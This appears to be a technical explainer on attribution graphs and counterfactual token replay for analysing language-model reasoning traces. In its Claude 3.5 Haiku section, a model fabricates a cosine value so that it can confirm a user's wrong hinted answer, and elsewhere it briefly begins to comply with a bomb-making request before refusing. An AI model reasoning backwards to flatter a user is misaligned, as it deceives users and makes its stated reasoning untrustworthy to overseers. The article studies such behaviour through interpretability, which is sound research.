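# Tracing causes through generated text: attribution graphs and long chain-of-thought reasoning

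## How a language model writes a reasoning trace, and what an attribution graph records

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Software generates text by running the network, picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers now train many models to write out their working before they answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens.

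Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's answers by studying what happens inside it. One of their main tools is the attribution graph, which maps the internal parts of the model that contributed to a single next-token prediction, with an arrow for each influence of one part on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the form now in common use. Attribution graphs are difficult to apply to reasoning because each graph covers one prediction, while a reasoning trace comes from thousands of predictions, each followed by a random choice of token.

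### The generation loop

Take a model that has just received a maths problem. Software splits the problem into tokens and runs them through the network, and one such run is a forward pass. For the last position in the text, the pass yields a list of numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

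T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At T = 0.6 they are 84% and 16%, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 100%. Many samplers also drop the least likely tokens. With a "top-p" of 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which sentences in a trace matter most, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout.

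The software then uses a random number generator outside the network to draw one token according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass takes it as input in the same form as any word the user typed, with nothing to show how probable it was. The network can process the whole prompt at once because all its tokens are there from the start, but it has to generate the response one token at a time, as an article in ACM Queue describes. The loop ends when the software draws the token that marks the end of the response.

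Because tokens are sampled, one prompt can lead to many different traces and answers. Bogdan and colleagues picked ten maths problems that their model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For problems like these, the model has a distribution over answers, and a sentence matters to the extent that including it shifts that distribution.

The usual measure of such a move is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

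D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a model answers yes or no, splitting 50/50 without a certain sentence in its trace and saying yes 90% of the time with it. With the first distribution as P and the second as Q, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the sentence moved the split only to 55/45, the divergence would be about 0.005, and if it didn't change the split at all, the divergence would be zero.

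Swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.37 instead of 0.51, so the measure is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't show which answer gained probability. A sentence that pushed the model to 90% no would also score 0.51. The measure becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows, which is a practical problem when researchers estimate both distributions from a hundred or so samples.

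### Inside one forward pass

At each position in the text, the network maintains a long vector called the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Each layer of the network then adds to it twice. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer does this:

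x_mid = x + Σ attention heads(x and the earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. All of the attribution described below depends on this.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position to produce a set of weights, called the attention pattern, that sum to one. It also applies a linear transformation to the vector at each of those positions and adds the results in proportion to the weights. For a given pattern, this copying is linear. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function and multiply by another matrix. Before each component reads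 the stream, a normalisation operation divides the vector by a measure of its size.

A later token never changes the vectors at earlier positions, so software does not recompute them on every pass. It stores what the attention heads need from them, the "key" and "value" vectors for every token at every layer, in the KV cache. Modular, a company that makes inference software, describes the cache as a kind of internal memory. Its contents depend only on the model and the tokens, so software could delete the cache and compute the same numbers again, apart from rounding differences.

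An early internal state can therefore affect a much later token in two ways. Attention heads in later passes can read it from the cache. It can also change the probabilities for the next token, and so which token is sampled, which changes the text that later passes process. An attribution graph traces only the first route.

### Features in place of MLP layers

The MLP layers are the awkward part to explain. A single neuron in them tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A transcoder gets round this by imitation. It is a second, much wider network that researchers train to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from the same input, while nearly all of its own units stay at zero on any given token. Those units are the features. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues used, two lines define it:

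z = ReLU(E·x + b)

ŷ = D·z + c

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, z holds the feature activations, ŷ approximates the layer's output, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of E), which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector (its column of D), which is added to ŷ in proportion to that activation. Training penalises the squared difference between ŷ and the true output. It also penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps them sparse.

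To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues found one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that responds most directly to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames. In a blind test on a larger model, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features and a possible one in another 8.

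An ordinary transcoder contributes only to the layer it imitates. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only at the first layer. However, in the ordinary graph the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it misdescribes the original model if the model does work that way.

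### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with its imitation produces a replacement model, which is not a very good copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow.

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt to correct for the transcoders' errors. They run the original model on the prompt, subtract the transcoder's output from the true MLP output at every layer and position, and add the difference back as a constant, called the error term. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values from that run. The local replacement model then matches every activation and logit of the original exactly, but only because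 the error terms guarantee it, and only for that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

Freezing the attention patterns simplifies the arithmetic. With patterns and denominators constant, and with features bridging the MLP layers, everything that passes between one feature and another is linear. But the graph then leaves out why the attention heads picked out particular tokens, which is sometimes what one wants to know. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token. It doesn't show that the heads picked out that token because it came after an earlier "Aunt". They write that the method has in many cases been "essentially useless" for this reason.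 Freezing the patterns is still common. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do so in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and list attention as future work, though there are now methods that explain the patterns themselves by features.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model on its one prompt. It has four kinds of node. There is a node for each feature active at each position, a node for the embedding of each token in the text, a node for each error term, and a node for each of the likeliest next tokens, standing for its logit. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

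A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is a linear weight. In the simplest case, with two ordinary transcoder features at the same position and no attention head between them, w is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If a head carries the information over from another position, w also includes the head's linear transformation and its frozen attention weight. The full w is the sum over all such routes. Embedding and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, and their vectors simply travel along the same routes.

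The input to a feature, before its activation function applies, is its pre-activation, and this is the sum of the feature's incoming edges (plus a constant, if the transcoder or the model has bias terms). Suppose a feature for Texas receives an edge from a Dallas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, an edge of 0.7 from the embedding of "state", and an edge of −0.3 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 2.0 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. With a threshold of 1, the Texas feature would be active at 2.4. (The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* for this sum adds up the weights w, but the sentence around it describes the sum of the edges A, which is what the arithmetic requires.)

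*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of planning in the Qwen-3 models, describes in detail how to compute the edges. The software starts from a target node's encoder vector and runs a backward pass, the gradient computation used in training, with the frozen parts blocked off. It then multiplies the gradient at each earlier node by what that node wrote into the stream. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the software doesn't need to add up the routes one by one. The software runs these passes first for the logits of the most likely next tokens, then for the features.

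Embedding nodes and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every chain of explanation in the graph begins at one of them. A chain that begins at an error node leaves part of the computation unexplained. In their section of a joint review by researchers from several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that in many cases error nodes are common enough to block the tracing of the important circuits. Starting at an embedding node seems harmless as long as the token came from the user. But a token that the model wrote earlier gets the same kind of node, so the graph omits the causal link between sampled tokens.

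### Direct and total effects

Each edge in an attribution graph is the direct effect of one node on another, meaning its influence when everything between them is held fixed. The total effect also includes influence that passes through whatever lies between them. For example, if a feature adds 1 to a logit directly and also raises a second feature, which adds another 2 to the logit as a result, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 3. Adding up the contributions of all paths from one node to the other gives the total effect.

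The distinction between direct and total effects also applies to sentences. "Let me check this another way" may have almost no direct effect on the answer at the end of a trace, because nothing in the last lines refers back to it. Its total effect may still be large if the check it led to turned up a mistake. Bogdan and colleagues estimate total effects between sentences by resampling, and direct effects by suppressing attention.

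What a total effect includes depends on what is allowed to change. Summing every path through an attribution graph lets the features respond to one another but holds the attention patterns and all the tokens fixed. Regenerating a trace from some point onward lets the tokens change too. Both quantities can be called a "total effect", and they can differ a great deal.

Researchers test whether the effects in a graph hold in the original model by changing features and watching the output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building the graphs, using a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, had features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original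 value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

Such tests are a weak check on direct effects. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with attention frozen, a change to one feature is almost bound to have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The experiment mainly tests the indirect effects further along. Across 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. They also found that the local replacement model responds to a disturbance much as the original does one layer later, but that the two diverge considerably over many layers. It therefore seems reasonable to use a graph as a source of hypotheses, but to check any long path in it before trusting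 it.

### Pruning back from one position

Even for a short prompt the full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers cut it down to the part that bears on the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight by its absolute value and rescale, so that the edges into each node sum to one. Call the resulting table of weights N. An entry of N is the share of a node's input that comes from one particular source. The entries of N² give the same for paths of two edges, those of N³ for paths of three, and the sum over paths of every length is

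B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. From B one can read off how much each node influences the final logits along all paths together, with each logit counting in proportion to its token's probability. The procedure ranks the nodes by this influence, keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total, and then does the same for the edges between them at about 98%. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

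The thresholds are a matter of judgement, as Ameisen and colleagues say. On one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and keeping 80% left 55. The ranking also misses effects on attention patterns, because no edge records them. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns.

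A pruned graph includes only what matters to the prediction at one position. Showing that the same token or feature mattered to another word in the text would take another graph. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe the graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computed 57 + 39 on one occasion, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

### Short prompts and long traces

Ameisen and colleagues first showed the method on very short prompts. Besides the acronym, they used "calc: 36+59=" and "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

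The number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, and Hanna and colleagues warn that the table of direct effects can become prohibitively large. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has about 235 active features per token. At that rate, a trace of 4,208 tokens would have nearly a million active features, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features. The two figures come from different models, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Graphs can be built without the full table. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and computing one for its short prompts takes between a few seconds and a minute or two.

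Reading the graphs is slower. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that it took a person a few hours per prompt, for prompts of "only tens of words". At two hours per graph, reading one for each of the 4,208 tokens in an average trace would take one person about four years of full-time work. The graphs would still not connect to one another, because each treats as given the tokens that the others explain.

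## Claude 3.5 Haiku: where the causal link between sampled tokens is lost

The gap between one graph and the next is easiest to see in responses short enough to follow word by word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. In two of these, a rhyming couplet and an arithmetic problem, an early computation affects the end of the response partly through the words written in between.

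### What a graph keeps when the model wrote the text

To build a graph, researchers run the prompt and the completed response through the model in a single forward pass. This reproduces the activations the model had while generating the response, apart from rounding. The graph therefore includes features active on the model's own words as well as the user's. It has an edge wherever an attention head's output carries information from one of these features to the position under study.

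The causal link is lost at the end of each earlier forward pass, where the sampler turns logits into a token. In the attribution graph as Ameisen and colleagues define it, the only logits are for the prediction being studied, and embeddings have no incoming edges. The graph therefore cannot contain an edge from the logits at an earlier position to the embedding of the token sampled from them.

It is not obvious what weight such an edge could have. The other edges are linear, so doubling the source doubles its contribution. The next token's embedding does not respond to the logits in this way. A small change in a logit usually leaves the drawn token as it was, and occasionally swaps it for another token with an unrelated embedding. (Holding the sampler's random draw fixed turns this into a question with a definite answer, and some researchers have taken that route.)

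The missing edge probably matters most for features in late layers. An attention head at a later position can read a feature only in layers above the one where the feature wrote to the residual stream. A feature that writes only in the last layer can therefore affect the rest of the response only by changing which token the sampler draws. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that their pruned graphs often have nodes in every layer at the final position, but only in the earlier layers at other positions. Features that promote a particular next word tend to be in late layers, so most of their influence on later text probably goes through sampled tokens.

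Anthropic researchers have described a two-word example that they left out of the paper. When asked what you call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" rather than "A", it needs some representation of the next word, and the researchers report that it works backwards from "astronomer". A graph for the token "astronomer" would include "An" as an input and might well show it ruling out words that start with a consonant. You would need a graph for "An" to find out that Claude wrote it because of "astronomer".

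### The rhyming couplet

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", with the software choosing the most likely token each time. Lindsey and colleagues found that an important part of the circuit for "rabbit" lay on the line break between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn fed features at the last position that promote the token "rabbit". The researchers had expected the graph to show improvisation, in which the model combines the rhyme with the sense only at the last position.

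So a graph of only the final token reveals the plan in this case. Within the forward pass, attention heads at the last position read the "rabbit" features from the line break, so the graph can trace that route.

The same graph also treats "His hunger was like a starving" as fixed input, so it can show what those words contribute to "rabbit" but not why the model wrote them. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph to explain the word "like". In it, the "rabbit" features on the line break activate features that are active before comparisons, and these promote "like". The "rabbit" features therefore help produce the last word by two routes. Attention carries them to the last position, and they also make the model more likely to write a phrase that an animal can complete. The graph for "rabbit" contains only the attention route. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let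 the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit".

Two sets of steering experiments give an idea of how much the other route matters. In one set, the researchers kept the second line as far as "starving" and measured how the model finished it. In the other, they let it write the whole second line afresh and estimated the distribution of last words from 500 samples per condition. Both sets changed features at the line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these figures for suppressing "rabbit", at the same strength in both:

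| Last word | Text fixed, no steering | Text fixed, "rabbit" suppressed | Line rewritten, no steering | Line rewritten, "rabbit" suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 81% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| habit | 19% | 95% | 34% | 26% |

The columns differ even without steering because of the words already in the text. Only 22% of lines written from scratch end in "rabbit", compared with 81% of lines that begin "His hunger was like a starving".

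Suppressing "rabbit" raises "habit" by 76 points when the text is fixed but lowers it by 8 points when the model rewrites the line. The sampling error on the 8-point fall is about 3 points, so the fall is probably real. The share of lines ending in "it" rose instead, from 34% to 44%. The paper does not say why, but someone who had only the fixed-text result would wrongly expect more lines to end in "habit".

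Injecting a "green" feature while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" is a less clean comparison, because the strengths differed. With the text fixed, at least 41% of completions ended in "green", many of them forced ones such as "gremlin green". With the line rewritten and a third of the injection strength, 73% did, in lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The freedom to write towards the word seems to make the injection more effective. Over a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. (The count may be generous, as one of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".)

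Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they looked at. They can't tell whether the model doesn't plan in the other poems or the transcoder lacks the features.

### The arithmetic problem with a hint

In the other case, the user asks for floor(5·cos(23423)), where floor means rounding down to a whole number. The user adds that they got 4 by hand and want to be sure. Claude 3.5 Haiku has no calculator and can't work out this cosine directly. It writes that the cosine lies between −1 and 1, so 5 times the cosine lies between −5 and 5. Then it writes that cos(23423) is about 0.8, that 5 times this is about 4, and that the user's calculation was right. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

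In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the "8" in "0.8", the user's suggested answer, 4, combines with features for 5 and for dividing by 5 to activate features for 4/5 = 0.8, which promote "8". The model works backwards from the answer it was offered, which the researchers call motivated reasoning. Some of the input for "5" comes from the problem and some from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5", so the circuit includes generated tokens. When the researchers suppressed five groups of features in turn, the probability of "8" fell each time from 67% to 9% or less.

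Once "0.8" is in the text, the later steps follow from it. Five times 0.8 is 4, and 4 rounded down is 4. Lindsey and colleagues did not publish graphs for these later tokens, but a graph for the "4" after "5 * cos(23423) ≈" would probably run from "5" and "0.8" to their product, perhaps with some contribution from the user's 4. The written "8" would be included as a given part of the input.

A graph for the last "4", in "So the answer is 4", would probably be even less informative. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists copied words as a failure case because the graph shows only an edge from the earlier word to the output. By the end of this response, there are several 4s that attention heads could copy. If they copied the one in the user's message, the graph would at least link the answer to the hint, but it would omit the division that produced 0.8. If they copied the one on the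 line above, the graph would look the same as one for an honest calculation.

The researchers also varied the hint and let the model write its response again, so the hint could affect the answer through the written text as well as through attention. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model wrote a cosine of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 respectively and confirmed the claim. With 3, it reached the right answer from a wrong cosine. A companion problem replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute. There, it wrote 0.8 and ended at 4 whatever the user claimed. This experiment establishes that the final answer depends on the hint, but the researchers needed the graph for "8" to see where the hint entered and by what calculation.

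The graph for "8" also does not show why the attention heads attend to the user's number. This is the frozen-attention problem, which arises within a single forward pass. A method that explained the attention patterns would solve this problem, but it would still not connect the "8" to the tokens that follow.

### When only the written word carries the information

Another case in the paper has almost no attention route. A user gives Claude 3.5 Haiku a phrase whose initials spell "BOMB", then asks it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model writes the word, starts to comply, and refuses in the next sentence. According to the graph for "BOMB", separate features promote the individual letters, and nothing in the model combines them into the concept. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model "doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it".

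The idea of a bomb enters the computation through the token "BOMB", which the model wrote without representing that idea. After the sampler adds the token to the text, the next forward pass reads it, and features for explosives become active. Once the model has written "To make a bomb", features for making bombs activate on those words, followed by features for harmful requests. These promote "However", the word that begins the refusal.

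A graph for "However" traces the refusal to the model's own phrase "To make a bomb" and stops at the embeddings. Lindsey and colleagues built other graphs to show how the user's puzzle led to that phrase. Even so, the transcript is only one of those the model could have produced. Just after the phrase, the model had roughly a 5% chance of beginning its refusal there, and if it had sampled a different token, there would have been no "However" to explain.

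### Effects through the text and effects at fixed text

To quantify the loss, suppose a model writes either plan A or plan B and then answers a question. An early feature raises the probability of plan A from 0.2 to 0.8. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 after plan A and 0.1 after plan B. The feature affects the answer only through the choice of plan.

The probability of "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 with the feature off and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 with it on. The feature's total effect is therefore 0.48, which equals the change in the plan's probability (0.6) times the plan's effect on the probability of "yes" (0.8).

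In a transcript where the model wrote plan A and answered "yes", the paths in the graph for "yes" start at the embeddings of the words in plan A. The feature that raised the probability of plan A has no path to the answer, so its effect in the graph is zero. The same would happen in a transcript with plan B. Adding up longer paths doesn't help, because any path from the feature to the answer would have to cross from a distribution to a sampled token.

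The general form follows from the product rule. Let a be the activation of the feature, y the text that the model writes between the feature and the answer, p(y; a) the probability of that text, and r(y; a) the probability of "yes" once the text is there. The expected outcome is

E(a) = Σ p(y; a) · r(y; a)

with the sum over all texts y, and its derivative is

dE/da = Σ (dp/da) · r + Σ p · (dr/da)

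The sum with dp/da is the effect through the text. The feature changes how likely each text is, and different texts lead to different answers. The sum with dr/da is the effect at fixed text, where the feature changes the answer through attention without changing any words. In the example, r doesn't depend on a, so the whole effect goes through the text.

An attribution graph covers only the effect at fixed text, and only for the one text that the model happened to write, not for the average over texts. It also covers only what passes through frozen attention patterns, and freezing attention can change the result a great deal. For the delayed refusal, Lindsey and colleagues set the features for a new sentence to zero in two experiments with the same words in the context. With attention frozen, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly, beginning with "I" 81% of the time. With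 attention free to change, it continued to comply, and the next word was "then" 98% of the time.

Graphs for the tokens in between can supply some of what is missing. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

dp/da = p · Σₜ d ln p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁; a) / da

Each term of this sum is the feature's effect on one written token with the preceding text held fixed. A graph for that token approximates this effect, provided it also includes the logits of the main alternatives. The alternatives are needed because raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability. The graph for "like" in the couplet is an example.

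But the outcomes r still have to come from somewhere else. Suppose plan B had also led to "yes" 90% of the time. The feature would favour plan A exactly as before, and every graph along plan A could be identical, but the total effect would be zero. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing what happens after plan B, which the model did not write.

A derivative can also mislead when the software always takes the most likely token, as it did for the couplet. In the example, the model would then write plan B with the feature off and plan A with it on, for a total effect of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But almost any small change to the feature would leave the plan the same, because the plan switches only at the point where A becomes more likely than B. Comparing complete runs with the feature on and off is safer here than taking a derivative.

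### Which token to explain

Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer has to pick a token before building a graph, and that choice can affect whether the same response looks sound or dishonest. In the hinted problem, a graph for the "8" shows the backward calculation, while a graph for a later "4" would probably show ordinary arithmetic or a copy.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tokens to trace well because they had a good idea of what they were looking for. Sometimes the wording of the response makes the choice easier. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so the graph for that token is a fair stand-in for the decision to refuse. The response that spelled out "BOMB" was harder, and they traced eight separate predictions in a reply of a few dozen words.

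Their list of failure cases starts with reasoning that does not depend on a single "crux" token. Models often reason over several sentences or paragraphs, so it isn't clear which tokens matter most. The list also includes prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, which their software could not handle at the time, and long chains of internal steps, because the tracing loses information at every step. Reasoning traces are prone to all of these failures. They are also prone to the copying problem, because the final answer usually repeats a value the model has already written.

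Tracing every token would avoid the choice, but it takes too much labour to be practical for long traces. Choosing by importance requires a way to measure it. The graph for the answer can't measure the importance of anything that acted through the text, so the feature in the plan example would rank last.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic and four other organisations, treats much of this as unsolved. Its description of attribution graphs as "execution traces" fits this problem rather well, since a trace of one forward pass records only how the model used its context. At the end of the review, Nanda and Lindsey suggest work on "token-space" mechanisms, meaning causal relationships between parts of the model's sampled output, and give Thought Anchors as an example. They list this work as an alternative to attribution graphs, not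 an extension of them.

They also ask whether graphs can scale to contexts of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and whether a few positions would dominate such graphs or the computation would be spread out. They ask what one could learn from graphs that explain something other than a logit, such as the activation of a chosen feature. This might help with copied answers, since one could trace the feature for an intermediate value and ignore the word that repeats it, though the paths would still begin at the embeddings of sampled tokens. They also ask whether one can tell when a chain of thought was causally important for the answer, which is largely a question about the effect through the text.

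### The case for holding the text fixed

Treating the text as fixed is still the right choice for explaining a single prediction, because the model's next-token distribution depends only on its weights and the tokens in front of it. If a person had typed "cos(23423) ≈ 0.8" into the model's response, every activation from there on would be the same. The history of the text explains how the model reached this point, but once the text is given, that history doesn't help explain what the model does next.

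Fixing the text has practical advantages too. It avoids sampling error, whereas an estimate from 500 rewritten lines is uncertain by a couple of percentage points. It also gives a well-defined target, the logit of a particular token at a particular position.

That last advantage disappears when the text can change. In the couplet, the graph explains why the model outputs "rabbit" after "starving". Most of the rewritten lines don't contain "starving", and they differ in length, so they have no corresponding position. To compare the lines, the researchers had to use a property that every line has, its last word. Long reasoning traces need the same change of target, from the logit of one token to something like the final answer, which the model can reach through many different wordings.

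A graph for a single prediction does not explain the whole response. If a feature is missing from the graph for the answer, it had little influence on the answer given the words the model had already written, at least by the routes the graph covers. The feature may still have influenced which words the model wrote before the answer.

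## Replaying the sampler's random draws to ask what else would have been written

Attribution graphs leave out the random draw that picks each token. Several researchers have added the draw to a causal model by treating it as another input. Once the random numbers are recorded, they and the logits determine the token, so one can compute which token the sampler would have picked with different logits and the same random numbers.

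### The Gumbel-max trick

There are many ways to turn random numbers into tokens with the right probabilities. Most of this work uses the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a number uᵢ evenly from between 0 and 1 and converts it into

gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

which follows the standard Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the logit zᵢ (divided by the temperature, if that isn't 1) and picks the token with the largest sum.

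If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and the random draws are 0.4 and 0.7, the noise added to the logits is 0.09 and 1.03. The sums are 2.09 and 2.03, so the sampler picks the first token. If a change to the prompt had lowered the first token's logit to 1.5, the same noise would have given sums of 1.59 and 2.03, and the sampler would have picked the second token.

Over many draws the first token wins 73% of the time, exactly as under softmax. The chance that token j's sum falls below some value x is exp(−e^(zⱼ − x)). Token i wins with a sum of x if all the other sums fall below x, and integrating over x gives

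P(i wins) = e^(zᵢ) ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x) Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) dx = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

So nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether a model's software samples this way.

### Inferring the noise and running the model again

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, turned the Gumbel-max trick into a causal model. They used it to estimate what would have happened to particular simulated sepsis patients under a different treatment policy. Following Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, they infer the noise from what happened, change the policy, and run the process again with the same noise.

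For text, the first stage is trivial if the software kept a record. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise from it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, handle text without a record. The token in the text must have had the largest sum of logit and noise, so they draw a value for that sum from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ln Σ e^(zⱼ). They then draw the other tokens' sums from their own shifted distributions, cut off at that value, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so repeating this gives a distribution of alternatives.

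The change can be to a word in the prompt, a word in the response, or the network itself. Without a change, replay returns the original text exactly, whereas fresh noise would usually produce a different text, so any difference under replay comes from the change. Making the change and sampling with fresh noise is called an intervention. Only reusing the original noise gives a counterfactual in Pearl's sense.

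Replaying the noise and drawing fresh noise give different results in the example of plans A and B, where a feature raises the probability of plan A from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose that a single token decides the plan and that the model wrote plan A with the feature on. The sampler picks plan A whenever plan A's noise exceeds plan B's by more than a threshold, which is −1.39 with the feature on and 1.39 with it off. Every draw that gives plan A with the feature off therefore also gives it with the feature on, so the chance that this run would still have written plan A with the feature off is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Since "yes" has probability 0.9 after plan A and 0.1 after plan B, the chance of "yes" with the feature off is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if the noise is replayed. With fresh noise it is 0.26.

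With the feature off, the model says "yes" with probability 0.26. Among the runs that wrote plan A with the feature on, the probability that they would have ended in "yes" without it is 0.30. The other 20% of runs wrote plan B with the feature on. They would have written plan B with the feature off too, and would then have said "yes" 10% of the time. Averaging over both groups gives 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26, which matches the overall rate. Oberst and Sontag prove that this match holds in general.

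If we also know that the run answered "yes", the chance of "yes" without the feature rises to about 0.33. The run keeps plan A with probability 0.25, in which case the same noise gives the same answer. Otherwise it switches to plan B, and the answer is still "yes" with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 0.33.

Sharing noise can also reduce the number of runs needed for a comparison. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes comparing two models, such as a small and a larger Llama, with the same noise. In the plan example, the average difference between feature on and feature off is 0.48 with or without shared noise. But sharing noise reduces the variance of the difference for one pair of runs from 0.38 to 0.25, so about a third fewer runs give the same precision.

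### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel noise because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the software picked token i, and a change then moves the probabilities from p to p′. Token j can replace i only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

that is, only if j's probability grew by a larger factor than i's. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks "A" at odds of 0.6 to 0.4. If a change moves the odds to 0.7 to 0.3, replay must pick "A" again. Gumbel-max meets the condition because the noise stays put. Token j lost to i the first time, so it can win only if its logit has risen relative to i's.

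Chatzi and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not generally hold if the software also drops unlikely tokens. This would affect the traces in *Thought Anchors*, which Bogdan and colleagues sampled with a top-p cut-off.

### What replay found in stories, census data and edited models

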